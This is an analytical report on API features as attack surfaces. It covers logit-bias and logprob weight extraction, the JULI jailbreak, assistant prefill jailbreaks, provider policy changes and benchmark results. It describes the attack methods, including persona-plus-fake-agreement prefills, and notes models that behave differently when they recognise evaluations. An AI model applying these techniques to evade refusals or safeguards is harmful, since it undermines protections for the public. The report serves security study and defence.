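Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, found the same weakness independently and did publish an estimate of GPT-3.5 Turbo's width. They measured it at between 4,600 and 4,650, but guessed that the true figure was 4,096, since developers usually choose powers of two and faulty outputs can only push the measurement up. Most known models of that width have around 7 billion parameters. If the guess is right, the last layer would hold about 410 million parameters, or roughly 6% of such a model.

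The attack copied part of the model and did not involve suppressing refusals. Its prompts were random text, so a model that refused every harmful request would have leaked just as much. The stolen layer is of little use by itself because it needs the hidden states that the rest of the network computes. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences and no obvious way to extend the method to a second layer. The work mattered because it was the first to extract exact parameters from a commercial language model, and because two ordinary developer settings made it possible.

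### What OpenAI and Google changed

The researchers told the affected companies about the attack in December 2023 and gave them the usual 90 days before publishing. According to their blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Google changed its API first and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024.

OpenAI kept both settings but changed how they interact. The server used to add the bias before calculating the logprobs it returned. Now the bias affects only which token the server picks, and the returned logprobs are those of the unbiased model. A caller can still force "ladle" into the soup sentence, but its reported logprob stays at −3.17. Biasing an obscure token no longer adds it to the list.

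At about the same time, OpenAI raised the number of logprobs per token from 5 to 20, as a developer noted in the OpenAI forum thread *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?* The increase was compatible with the fix because 20 likely tokens at each position reveal little about the other 100,000, and they differ from prompt to prompt.

The blog post says that both companies limited requests that combine logprobs with logit bias, but it does not give Google's exact rule. The vulnerable Google model was PaLM 2, which the team did not attack because only OpenAI had given permission in advance. Its successor, Gemini, had no logit bias setting when O_P asked Google for one. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its models were not vulnerable to this attack.

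Some developers lost a feature they had used. In *Logit_bias does not work now*, one described putting a bias of 100 on a few tokens so that the returned logprobs would cover only those. This is useful for multiple-choice questions, where the caller wants probabilities only for the options. With 20 candidates per token, the list will often include the options anyway, but any option outside it gets no logprob.

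OpenAI could have chosen other fixes. Carlini and colleagues suggested replacing logit bias with a list of banned tokens, which would keep its most common use but remove the ability to make a word slightly more or less likely. Adding noise to the logits would also hide the structure, but it would make the output somewhat worse. A provider could also disguise the model's width, as the researchers did when they made GPT-2 Small look 1,024 dimensions wide by adding small random components to its last layer. Finlayson and colleagues considered a different architecture the most complete remedy, but it requires training a new model.

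Separating the two settings made copying more expensive but still possible. A caller who can't see biased logprobs can still find a token's logit by raising the token's bias until the model outputs it. The best version of this method needed 3.7 requests per logit, compared with 0.25 before, and was somewhat less precise. Carlini and colleagues estimated that copying became about ten times as expensive overall. Finlayson and colleagues used a less efficient method and estimated a cost of $16,384 for a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared with $410 to $2,724 when biased logprobs were available.

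These methods also need a temperature of 0 so that the server reliably returns the highest-scoring token. OpenAI's newer models don't accept a custom temperature when they reason, which probably makes copying harder still, whatever the restriction's purpose.

Log-probabilities can reveal minor secrets about a model even without logit bias. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues identified the number format of a model's logits from a single API call. They searched for a constant that, when added to all the returned logprobs, gives numbers the format can represent exactly. They concluded that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a 32-bit format and that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a 16-bit one. This might be of some interest to a competitor, since smaller formats make a model cheaper to run.

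### Log-probabilities and refusals

*JULI* (Wang, Hu and Wagner, 2025), presented at ICLR 2026, describes an attack that uses log-probabilities to get harmful answers from hosted models. The attack needs the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens at each position. The paper's summary presents this as the only access required, but the attack also needs an endpoint that will continue a partial answer supplied by the caller, which makes it partly a prefill attack. An earlier method, LINT, needed the 500 most likely tokens, far more than any current API returns.

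The hosted targets were Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both since superseded. GPT-4o-mini rated the harmfulness of the answers to AdvBench requests on a scale up to 5. The table also shows a stricter score that the researchers designed to reward concrete information.

| Method | 2.5 Pro, harm | 2.5 Pro, information | 2.5 Flash, harm | 2.5 Flash, information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.02 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
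| Short agreeable prefill | 1.91 | 1.21 | 2.09 | 1.29 |
| FLIP (disguised prompt) | 2.52 | 1.38 | 3.13 | 1.33 |
| JULI | 4.19 | 3.19 | 2.52 | 1.74 |

On Gemini Flash, JULI beat the disguised prompt only on the stricter score. That score deserves more weight because it matched the ratings of two human raters more closely, while the ordinary harm score was often high for answers that only agreed to help. These results are average ratings, so they are not comparable with attack success rates.

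The comparison with the short prefill suggests that the logprobs contributed a good deal to JULI's success on Gemini 2.5 Pro. It does not isolate their effect, however, because JULI also controlled the answer throughout, while the prefill supplied one fixed opening.

Wang, Hu and Wagner explain the result by arguing that a model's knowledge of a harmful answer remains visible in its token probabilities even when it refuses. They found that more than 85% of the tokens in a set of harmful answers were among the model's five most likely candidates. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model had already been given the harmful answer up to each point, and most words in any fluent text are easy to predict from what comes before. A comparison with harmless text on the same subjects would have shown how much of the 85% reflects dangerous knowledge.

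Fewer logprobs weakened the attack but did not stop it. On Llama-3-8B, the stricter score fell from 3.05 with logprobs for the full vocabulary to 2.21 with logprobs for only five tokens. A version of the same model trained with circuit breakers, which disrupt harmful output from inside the network, resisted the attack much better: the API form of JULI scored 0.75 against it.

Providers can hide token probabilities and return only text. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Decoding Attacks on Black-Box LLMs*, found that this makes attacks harder but does not end the risk, though the interfaces they studied also allowed prefill.

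### Who returns log-probabilities now

OpenAI and Google both offer log-probabilities on some models. OpenAI's limit is 20 candidates per token, and Wang, Hu and Wagner give Gemini's as five. They also mention that DeepSeek returns log-probabilities.

Published tests have obtained logprobs from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and from Gemini 2.0, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro, all of which are older models. OpenAI warns that support for its settings varies among newer reasoning models, so its latest model may not return any logprobs even though the reference lists a limit of 20.

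Software that relies on logprobs needs a fallback, because their availability depends on the endpoint as well as the model, and even an accepted request may return none. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, a developer reported that Gemini 2.0 Flash rejected a request for logprobs through the endpoint that Google provides for software written for OpenAI's API. When developers complained about empty results, particularly with long prompts, OpenAI replied in *Missing logprobs in Chat Completions response* that the field is optional and can be empty even when requested.

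### Whether withholding them is worth it

The case for withholding log-probabilities altogether to protect against copying is fairly weak. OpenAI's narrower change already raised the estimated cost of copying GPT-3.5 Turbo's last layer about tenfold, from $8,000 to $80,000. Students and hobbyists cannot pay that, but a rival company easily could. It would probably not bother, because one layer is worth little to it and it can train a model on ordinary text outputs instead.

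The number of requests may be a bigger obstacle than the price. Finding the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo took up to 40 million requests. At 1,000 requests a minute, that takes about four weeks, and ten times as many requests would take nine months. A provider would have plenty of time to notice this traffic, although a determined customer could spread it over many accounts. Finlayson and colleagues also point out that the initial work only needs to be done once. Anyone who has the result can then reconstruct a full list of probabilities from a few thousand values instead of 100,000.

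Removing logprobs would also raise costs for honest users. With logprobs, a company that sorts customer messages and sends the doubtful ones to a person can get a confidence score from the same single token that carries the label. Without them, it could sample the label 100 times for each message and count the results, which would give a 90% confidence estimate a standard error of three percentage points. The company would pay for 100 output tokens per message, plus 100 rounds of reasoning if the model reasons first. It would bear the extra cost on every message, whereas an attacker would bear it once per model or once per harmful answer. Outside auditors would also lose a way to check whether a provider has quietly changed its model.

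The argument is stronger for refusals, because the logprobs made a clear difference on Gemini 2.5 Pro and a single harmful answer can matter. But a provider could block JULI just as well by declining to continue answers that the caller has started. This would also block the method that still worked on the text-only interfaces, while letting developers keep their confidence scores.

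## Assistant prefill: OpenAI's refusal and Anthropic's withdrawal

OpenAI does not let callers write the start of a model's answer, known as prefill, and its staff have given safety as the reason. Anthropic allowed prefill, and an employee defended it in early 2025. The company withdrew it from new models in February 2026, explaining that most uses no longer needed it.

### Unfinished answers and invented turns

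People use the word "prefill" for two practices. Usually it means that the caller writes the start of an answer and the model continues it, which Anthropic calls a partial-turn prefill. A caller can also invent complete earlier turns for the model, which Anthropic calls full-turn prefills, and then ask a new question.

A caller can easily invent turns because their program sends the server the whole conversation with every request, including the model's earlier replies, and can change those replies first. Legitimate programs also invent or change replies, for example to show the model a few good answers or to shorten a long conversation.

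Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes an unfinished answer as a more powerful technique than an invented history. The difference probably comes from where the model starts writing. An unfinished answer takes it past the opening, where Qi and colleagues found most of the effect of safety training. After an invented history, the model still chooses the first token of its answer, so the technique works less directly, by making harmful answers look normal for that conversation.

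### Why OpenAI withheld prefill

An OpenAI employee told developers in the OpenAI forum thread *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI* that the company had no plans to allow prefill. The employee would have liked to release it because it is so useful for prompt engineering, but said it worked too well and "gets around some of our policy/safety training". The employee also denied that OpenAI was withholding the control to keep its product simple.

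Prefill is both useful and dangerous because the model tends to continue from the opening it is given. A developer can get JSON by prefilling an opening brace, and an attacker can use the same behavior to get a harmful answer by prefilling a sentence that agrees to the request. Providers can train a model to break off when a prefill leads toward harmful content, but this training is imperfect. Where it fails, they have to check the model's output or stop accepting prefills.

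The employee gave no test results, but the later measurements by Zhang and colleagues support the claim, including for OpenAI's own open-weight model, gpt-oss.

### The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic staff

Staff of OpenAI and Anthropic discussed prefill publicly after Evan Hubinger asked, in the LessWrong thread *evhub's Shortform*, what Anthropic should do differently. Hubinger leads Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, whose job includes finding places where the company may be making a safety mistake.

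Ted Sanders of OpenAI suggested that Anthropic disable prefill in its API. Sanders called prefill a known way to jailbreak models and believed no model, including Claude, resisted it perfectly. OpenAI had disabled prefill for safety, though it knew customers loved the extra control.

Sanders also argued that the major providers could plausibly all adopt this rule, and that the longer some of them held out, the more likely everyone was to give up and serve models in less safe configurations. Sanders presented this as a personal opinion and was open to the counterargument that prefill adds little harm beyond what other jailbreaks make possible. When another reader took "prefilling" to mean an invented conversation history, Sanders explained that the proposal was mainly about unfinished answers, though OpenAI also let callers invent complete ones.

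One commenter disagreed, arguing that companies could get more resistance to jailbreaks for the same cost in other ways, and that jailbreaks should not take priority over other concerns except as practice for future problems. They even leaned towards giving the public access to models without refusals, alongside the ordinary ones. But they accepted that responsible companies would probably need strong resistance to jailbreaks once models could give somewhat more help with biological weapons. This exception matters more now because models have become much more capable.

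Hubinger replied to Sanders on 3 February 2025 that Anthropic allowed prefill partly because "we think Constitutional Classifiers are robust to prefill". These classifiers screen a model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic announced them the same day in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which probably explains why Hubinger wrote that he could give this reason "now". At the start of the thread, he had warned that he would probably not reply to suggestions, to avoid revealing anything private.

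Hubinger states on his profile that his comments do not represent Anthropic's positions, so his reply is good evidence of what people at the company believed but not an official statement of policy.

The argument is reasonable, since an output classifier does not depend on who wrote the first words of an answer. Anthropic reported that a prototype withstood thousands of hours of attempts by human testers to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on many harmful requests. However, it also refused too many harmless requests and needed a lot of extra computing power. An updated version was similarly robust in tests with synthetic data and increased refusals by only 0.38%.

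But Hubinger gave no figures for prefill. A classifier also protects only against the harms its developer built it to recognize, so prefill could still weaken refusals on other subjects.

### Pola's objection about long histories

Abhinav Pola objected that Anthropic's public challenge, which invited people to break the classifiers, seemed to allow only one turn of prefill. Pola wrote that real attackers typically invent hundreds of turns. Pola was fairly confident that defences against this would work in time, but doubted that the challenge had collected a sample of attacks representative enough to show that prefill was worth its risks.

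Pola had also run a small experiment on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with WMDP-bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology relevant to weapons. Pola put 100 invented exchanges before each question. The model declined 1.5% of the questions when Pola sent the exchanges through the API as separate user and assistant turns, but declined every question when Pola wrote the exchanges out as plain text with the speakers' names in front.

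If the two versions were otherwise the same, the model was influenced far more by turns the API had labelled as the model's own than by a transcript anyone could have typed. That would make the API's role labels themselves a source of risk.

The experiment was informal, and its result is hard to generalize. Pola's comment omits the number of questions and the refusal rate without invented turns, so it is unclear how many refusals the history removed. Choosing an option in a multiple-choice test is also much less harmful than writing instructions for a weapon. Pola offered no evidence that real attacks typically use hundreds of turns, and in earlier experiments had seen the model detect the trick and stop. Anthropic retired the model in October 2025.

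Pola called removing prefill an easy way to take a tool away from automated jailbreaking. But Pola's experiment used complete invented turns, and Sanders's proposal was mainly about unfinished answers. A provider could follow that proposal and remain just as exposed to Pola's attack, as OpenAI presumably was.

To stop invented turns, a provider would have to store the conversation itself or check that the caller had not changed it. Anthropic has since introduced such a check for a different purpose, described in *Preserved thinking*. On some recent models, the server compares the earlier conversation with the one that produced the model's encrypted reasoning text and returns an error if they differ. A caller can still edit the conversation by agreeing to let the server drop the affected reasoning, so the check does not prevent invented histories. Anthropic also still supports editing earlier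 messages for legitimate reasons.

### The withdrawal in Claude 4.6

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 without support for prefill. The launch entry in Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* mentions the change in one sentence and gives no reason for it. The entries for the preceding months contain no advance notice. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed on 17 February with the same restriction.

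On these and later models, a request that ends with an unfinished answer returns an error. Earlier models still accept prefill, so customers' software kept working until they switched to a newer model. But only one of the sixteen models covered in Anthropic's prompting guide, Claude Haiku 4.5, predates the change.

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* explains the withdrawal by saying that models have become intelligent enough, and follow instructions well enough, that most uses of prefill no longer require it. The explanation does not mention safety.

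The timing fits this reason. Anthropic introduced structured outputs, which covered one of the main uses of prefill, in beta in November 2025. It took them out of beta on its own API on 29 January 2026, one week before it launched Opus 4.6. They were still in beta on Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft Foundry, so customers there had a less convenient replacement.

But low demand does not fully explain why Anthropic blocked prefill instead of just advising against it. Safety may have been a factor. In the Opus 4.6 system card, published the same month, Anthropic noted that harmful responses to prefills no longer created a real-world opportunity for misuse, because the public API did not allow prefill. So the company knew the change had a safety benefit, but this does not show that safety was the motive.

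Anthropic may also have had a technical reason. With Opus 4.6, it began recommending a mode in which the model decides how much to reason before it answers, and a prefilled answer leaves no obvious place for that reasoning. This would only partly explain the withdrawal, since developers could still use Opus 4.6 without extended reasoning.

Anthropic has explained its motive for other restrictions. For example, it said it introduced the check on encrypted reasoning to stop rivals from training their own models on Claude's reasoning. It has not cited safety as a reason for withdrawing prefill, which is weak evidence that safety was not the main reason.

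### What developers were told to use instead

Anthropic lists five common uses of prefill and recommends a replacement for each.

| Former use of prefill | Recommended replacement | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing a format or choosing a label | Structured outputs, or a tool that accepts only the listed labels | The format applies to the whole output, not just its start |
| Skipping an introduction | An instruction to answer directly | The model may still add one, which software then has to remove |
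| Getting past an unnecessary refusal | A clear prompt | The model can still refuse |
| Continuing an interrupted answer | A user message that quotes the end of the answer and asks for the rest | The model starts a new answer, which may not join up exactly |
| Repeating reminders in a long conversation | Reminders in user messages, or context supplied through tools | The reminder no longer appears as the model's own words |

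For controlling output format, the replacement is often better than prefill. Prefilling an opening brace makes JSON more likely but doesn't guarantee valid JSON. Anthropic suggests that developers first ask for the format in the prompt, because newer models can reliably match complex schemas, especially with retries.

In September 2026, Anthropic also restricted one of the replacements for prefill when it stopped letting callers force Claude Fable 5.1 to use a tool. A developer who sorts messages by making the model call a tool with a fixed list of labels can still offer that tool, but the model may not call it. Anthropic directs developers who need a guaranteed format to structured outputs or strict tool use.

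Anthropic's advice on refusals shows that it knew customers used prefill to get past them. It describes these refusals as unnecessary, and many probably were, but prefill can also get past justified ones. The company now expects a clear prompt to be enough because Claude has become better at deciding when to refuse. The lower rate of excessive refusals it reported for Opus 4.6 than for other recent Claude models supports this. Developers who still encounter a mistaken refusal can no longer use prefill to get around it quickly.

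The new method for continuing an interrupted answer gives some protection that prefill lacked. The quoted text appears in the user's message, so it isn't presented as the start of the model's own response. The model also chooses the first token of the continuation and can refuse there. This is slightly inconvenient when resuming a long report that stopped halfway, but it restores the model's best opportunity to refuse when a caller has started a harmful answer.

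Anthropic's list leaves out role-play, where the company once recommended prefill to keep a character's voice consistent. Developers can still describe the character in a prompt, but they can no longer write the character's first words for the model to continue.

### Failures and workarounds

The withdrawal also affected software whose developers were not deliberately using prefill. An agent program, which calls a model repeatedly to complete a task, can end up with a conversation whose last message comes from the model. Older Claude models continued from that message, but newer ones return an error.

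*Bug*, a report on Google's developer forum, describes this problem with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in Google's coding tool Antigravity. Sessions ran normally for a while and then failed with a prefill error. One session used 130 credits before failing and produced nothing useful. The user who filed the report suspected that Antigravity was assembling the message history incorrectly, which would mean the new rule had exposed a bug in the tool.

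Agno, which makes a framework for building agents, released a fix on 2 April 2026 for conversations that end with a model's message. These had caused silent failures or malformed requests, according to Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026). Agno's software now detects the affected models and adds a user message at the end.

The user message that the software adds prevents the error but does not restore prefill. The model treats its unfinished answer as a completed earlier turn, which Anthropic still accepts, and starts a new one. Developers could also instruct the model to begin with particular words, but it can ignore the instruction or refuse.

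### Why Anthropic still tests prefill

Anthropic continued to use prefill in its own safety tests after withdrawing it from customers. In its automated behavioural audit, one model, the auditor, tests another for bad behaviour. When Anthropic tested Opus 4.6, the auditor was a version of Claude Opus 4.5 without the usual training to refuse. It could write the system prompt and user messages, invent tools and their results, prefill Opus 4.6's answers, and go back to try a different approach.

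The auditor started from about 770 descriptions of possible problems. Anthropic ran each one three times, which produced around 2,400 investigations per model. The same version of Opus 4.5 also scored the transcripts. One score, "full-turn prefill susceptibility", measures concerning behaviour after the auditor has inserted harmful turns attributed to the model. Customers can still insert such turns, so the score is directly relevant to misuse.

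Anthropic kept unfinished answers for the model to continue in the audit because they provide modest additional help in getting it to describe itself and reveal related information. A model might give a polished answer when asked about its goals but say something different when continuing from an opening it did not write.

Invented turns are also useful for studying rare failures. The probability that a model takes a harmful first step and then continues is

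$$P(\text{step and continuation}) = P(\text{step}) \times P(\text{continuation} \mid \text{step})$$

If a model takes the harmful step once in 100,000 conversations, an audit of 2,400 conversations has only about a 2% chance of including it. An auditor who inserts the step can measure how often the model continues. A model that continues half the time is much more worrying than one that nearly always stops and corrects itself, even if both take the first step equally rarely.

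The result is only an estimate of how a model would respond to its own mistake. A model may detect that the inserted words are unlike its own, or recognize the situation as a test. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 could often distinguish evaluations from real use even when its output did not mention the distinction, and thought this awareness might modestly reduce its bad behaviour.

The withdrawal also changed how Anthropic scored the audit. Anthropic told the scoring model not to count Opus 4.6's continuations of prefilled answers towards many of the criteria, because customers could not obtain them. The same harmful continuation from Opus 4.5, which still accepted prefill, could count against that model. Overall, the company found about the same level of misaligned behaviour in the two models.

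This is a sensible way to estimate what customers can do, but it makes the scores less useful for comparing the models themselves. Opus 4.6 could receive a better score just because its API is more restrictive. The effect may be small, since Anthropic also told the auditor to use fewer unfinished answers with all the models it tested.

If someone stole the model's weights or found another way to prefill it, the API restriction would no longer help. Any remaining protection would have to come from the model's training or from safeguards the new operator chose to run. Tests with prefill show how much of the protection comes from the model itself.

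### How well the arguments hold up

OpenAI's claim that prefill weakens refusals is well supported. It is less certain that removing prefill prevents much harm, because attackers have other methods. When Wang, Hu and Wagner tested Gemini models, a disguised prompt worked better than a short agreeable prefill and needed no special control.

Prefill still makes an attacker's work easier. The same short opening can work on many requests, while a disguised prompt usually takes more effort to write. An attacker can also combine prefill with other controls, as Wang, Hu and Wagner did with log-probabilities. Removing prefill should therefore make some attacks harder without preventing jailbreaks in general.

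The case for allowing prefill was stronger in early 2025 than it is now. Developers had fewer good alternatives, and Anthropic had just introduced classifiers as a defence that did not depend on the model's first words. Since then, structured outputs have replaced prefill for much formatting work. The classifiers also protect against invented histories and disguised prompts, so providers have good reason to use them whether or not they allow prefill.

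Sanders hoped for a shared rule against offering prefill and called it an equilibrium, which in game theory means that no provider could do better by breaking the rule alone. That is doubtful if customers love prefill, because a provider that offered it while its rivals did not would attract some of their customers, and much of the resulting harm would fall on other people. Each provider would therefore be tempted to offer prefill, even if all of them preferred that nobody did.

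Good replacements reduce that temptation, because a control that few people need attracts fewer customers. Anthropic's practical reason for withdrawing prefill could therefore make Sanders's safety rule easier to maintain, even if Anthropic didn't consider safety in its decision.

DeepSeek offers prefill as a beta feature, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can prefill its responses. The restrictions at OpenAI and Anthropic still have some value as long as their models are more capable than those that accept prefill, because an attacker who depends on the technique has to use a weaker model.

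## Tests of prefill across models and hosting providers

Prefill weakens refusals more in some models than in others, and only some hosting providers let callers use it. Researchers have tested open-weight models most thoroughly, because anyone who runs one can write the start of its answers. Tests of hosted models are fewer and harder to interpret, partly because providers differ in how they handle an unfinished answer.

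### Fifty open-weight models

*Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) reports the largest of these tests. The researchers, all at the non-profit research institute FAR.AI, tested 50 models from six developers, including Meta's Llama 3 and 4, Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Their main test set has 179 plainly harmful requests, focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

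The researchers devised 23 types of prefill and prepared five versions of each for every request, so each model received every request with 115 different prefills. They generated most of the prefills with a publicly available version of Google's Gemma 3 that no longer refuses requests. For comparison, they also sent each request 115 times without a prefill.

Two safety models evaluated the answers without access to the prefill. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard rated from 0 to 5 how much an answer would help someone do harm, and Qwen3Guard classified the answer as harmful or not. An attempt counted as successful only if the rating was at least 4 and Qwen3Guard classified the answer as harmful.

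Struppek and colleagues report two attack success rates. Let *S*(*r*, *a*, *v*) be 1 if version *v* of opening type *a* succeeded on request *r*, and 0 if it failed. With *R* as the set of requests, the rates are

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{best}} = \max_{a} \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} \max_{v} S(r,a,v), \qquad \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{any}} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} \max_{a,v} S(r,a,v)$$

The "best" rate is the success rate of the most successful type of opening, with five tries per request. The "any" rate is the share of requests for which at least one of the 115 tries worked.

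Repeating a request many times can make a small weakness look large. Even without prefill, DeepSeek-R1 gave a harmful answer to 83% of the requests when the researchers kept asking, so prefill could add little to its "any" rate. Prefill's effect is clearer in the results for Kimi-K2-Thinking, from Moonshot AI, and Qwen3-Next, which refused far more reliably without it.

The researchers looked most closely at six large, recent models. The "best" rate was 74% for Z.ai's GLM-4.7 and over 90% for Kimi-K2-Thinking, DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120b and the non-reasoning version of Qwen3-Next. The reasoning version of Qwen3-Next was more resistant, at about 32%, but its "any" rate was still 75%. The "any" rate was close to 100% for nearly all the other models.

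Success rates varied widely with the wording of the opening. On average across the six models, a generic expression of agreement succeeded on 19.6% of requests, one that named the subject of the request on 47.1%, and the most effective type on 73.7%. A test that uses only generic agreement can therefore make a model look much safer than it is.

Larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones from the same family, and in one Qwen3 series they were more vulnerable. Struppek and colleagues conclude that training matters more than size. This is plausible, but they based the comparison on the "any" rate, which was already near 100% for most models, so a modest benefit from size would hardly show.

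### Results for reasoning models

For reasoning models, the researchers usually placed the prefill at the start of the reasoning text. DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7, Kimi-K2-Thinking and the Qwen3 models often wrote detailed harmful instructions while reasoning and then refused in the final answer. The researchers counted these cases as successful attacks because anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its reasoning. Many would probably count as failures on a hosted service that returns only a summary of the reasoning.

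gpt-oss-120b mostly noticed the problem while reasoning, and its "any" rate was only 25%. The rate rose to at least 99% when the researchers left the reasoning empty and prefilled the answer itself. This made the model worse at hard problems: its score on a set of mathematics questions, 96.2% without prefill, fell by 10 to 54 percentage points with almost all types of opening. An attacker who mainly wants facts may not mind.

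Openings tailored to one model worked even better. For the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next, a tailored opening raised the success rate from about 32% to 54.8%, and to 83.8% when the researchers also ended the reasoning right after the prefill. A patient attacker could therefore probably achieve higher success rates against the more resistant models than those reported.

Struppek and colleagues did not check whether the harmful answers were correct, but they expect most were, since the models are generally accurate on ordinary questions. Accuracy on ordinary questions is weak evidence of accuracy on weapons, where a model can be fluent and wrong. The requests were also fairly general and needed little reasoning. The test shows that prefill removes refusals from almost any open-weight model of early 2026, but it doesn't measure how dangerous the resulting text is.

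### Trend Micro's test of hosted models

In April 2026, Kien Do, a software developer at the security company Trend Micro, published a smaller test titled *Sockpuppeting*, a recent name for prefill attacks. The test is useful because it covers commercial models and several clouds. Each model received 420 probes (single attempts) to make it write malicious code or reveal its system prompt.

| Model | Host | Successes out of 420 | Rate |
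|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google Vertex AI | 66 | 15.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Google Vertex AI | 35 | 8.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | Self-hosted | 14 | 3.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Self-hosted | 13 | 3.1% |
| GPT-4o | Microsoft Azure | 6 | 1.4% |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | Self-hosted | 3 | 0.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Microsoft Azure | 2 | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Google Vertex AI | 0 | Request rejected |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Amazon Bedrock | 0 | Request rejected |
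| Llama-3.1-8B | Amazon Bedrock | 0 | Request rejected |

Trend Micro sells the scanner that ran the test, and Do recommends using it. The company gains if customers believe the problem is widespread, although most of the rates it reports are low. Some numbers in the write-up are also inconsistent. Do mentions eleven models but lists ten, and mentions 14 attack variants but names 13. Fourteen variants, two goals and 30 prompts per goal would make 840 probes, not the 420 reported.

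A more serious problem is that Do reports no results without prefill, so readers can't tell how many of the successes depended on it. GPT-4o-mini complied only when the prompt presented the harmful request as text to repeat, and some models might comply with such a prompt without prefill.

The most effective variants combined prefill with other techniques. They began with an instruction to play an unrestricted assistant or a debugging mode, followed by an invented reply in which the model agreed, and then the request. Some attempts to extract the system prompt also used optimized nonsense strings. The rates measure these combinations, so prefill may account for most of their effect or very little.

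Some of the successes were also harmless in practice. The two examples of malicious code are one-line demonstrations of a common website attack that any beginner's guide to web security covers. In the example of a leaked system prompt, the model made up a configuration.

Qwen3-30B Instruct was almost five times as resistant as Qwen3-32B, which Do attributes to instruction tuning. That ratio comes from only 3 successful attacks against 14, and the two models also differ in architecture. Struppek and colleagues also found the 30-billion-parameter model slightly more resistant and thought its architecture might be the reason.

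### Why the two sets of numbers differ so much

Do's highest rate is 15.7%, while many of Struppek and colleagues' rates exceed 90%. Much of the gap arises because Do reports the share of individual attempts that succeed, whereas Struppek and colleagues count a success if any of 5 or 115 attempts works. If every attempt on Gemini 2.5 Flash had an independent 15.7% chance of success, at least one of five attempts would succeed 57% of the time, and at least one of 115 would almost always succeed. Even at Qwen3-32B's rate of 3.3%, at least one of 115 attempts would succeed 98% of the time.

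Real attempts are not independent, and the two tests used different requests, openings and judges, so the calculation shows only that the results do not contradict each other.

Requests to the three rejected models never reached them, so their zeros don't measure how well the models themselves would resist. The zeros don't fully describe the protection either, because a caller can leave out the unfinished answer and still send the persona and the invented agreement, followed by a user message. Anthropic accepts such a history on its newest models. According to Do, the block eliminates the entire attack surface, but it removes only the last part of the most effective variants.

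### Three ways to handle an unfinished answer

When a conversation ends with a partial answer, a server can reject the request, treat the partial answer as a finished turn, or continue it. The last two can look alike to a caller because neither returns an error.

The difference lies in how the server prepares the conversation for the model. It joins all the messages into one text, with markers that show where each turn begins and ends. To continue an answer, it leaves the last turn open. To treat the answer as finished, it closes that turn and opens a new one. If *x* is the conversation, *ŷ* the caller's partial answer and *m* the markers that end one turn and start the next, the model's first new token *y* comes from

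$$y \sim P(\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}) \quad \text{(continuing)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad y \sim P(\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}, m) \quad \text{(new turn)}$$

Suppose the caller prefills the response with "To make soup, you'll need a". A model that continues the text will probably write "pot". A model that starts a new turn might repeat the whole sentence, apologize for the interruption or list some ingredients. If the request is harmful, starting a new turn gives the model another chance to refuse.

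This distinction explains an apparent disagreement about OpenAI's models. Do describes OpenAI's own API as blocking prefill and Azure, which hosts the same models, as accepting it. *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel* (Brůna, Bridges and Ek, 2026) reports that OpenAI's two main endpoints ignore the supplied text and begin a new response. Developers describe something in between. A GPT-4o user in the OpenAI forum thread *Assistant prompt is ignored when generating completions* found that the model ignored a supplied opening or repeated it in the answer. A reply in the thread *Can the API continue generation exactly after the last assistant message* explained that OpenAI always starts a new message, which may or may not continue from where the last one stopped. The original GPT-4 usually did continue from there.

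All of this makes sense if OpenAI treats the text as a finished earlier turn. The request goes through, so the API seems to accept prefill. The model reads the text as part of the history and sometimes continues from it. But the caller has not written the start of the new answer, so OpenAI has still prevented what it wanted to prevent. Do also writes that OpenAI's API rejects these requests, but cites only the employee's statement that OpenAI would not offer prefill.

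Azure seems to handle the text the same way. In Do's example of a successful attack on GPT-4o, the supplied opening had started a JSON object, but the model's reply started another one with a different field name. A true continuation would have stayed inside the first object. The results for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini are therefore better evidence about invented history and disguised requests than about prefill.

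The self-hosted results may have the same problem. Some software for running open-weight models continues a final answer by default, and some starts a new turn unless the request asks for a continuation. Do reports that the servers accepted the requests, but they would have done so in either case. If some servers started new turns, that would help explain the low success rates. Do mentions an earlier study by Dotsinski and Eustratiadis in which simple prefills succeeded on about 95% of requests with Qwen-8B. In Do's own test of the larger Qwen3-32B, 3.3% of attempts succeeded.

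Developers can usually find out how an endpoint handles prefill by sending it half of a harmless sentence as the prefill. A single test can be misleading, because a model that starts a new turn will sometimes continue the sentence by chance.

### Current practice

Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* states that Claude 4.6 and later models reject prefills, and that only older models accept them. According to Anthropic's *Claude API errors*, a prefill sent to a newer model returns an error stating that the conversation must end with a user message.

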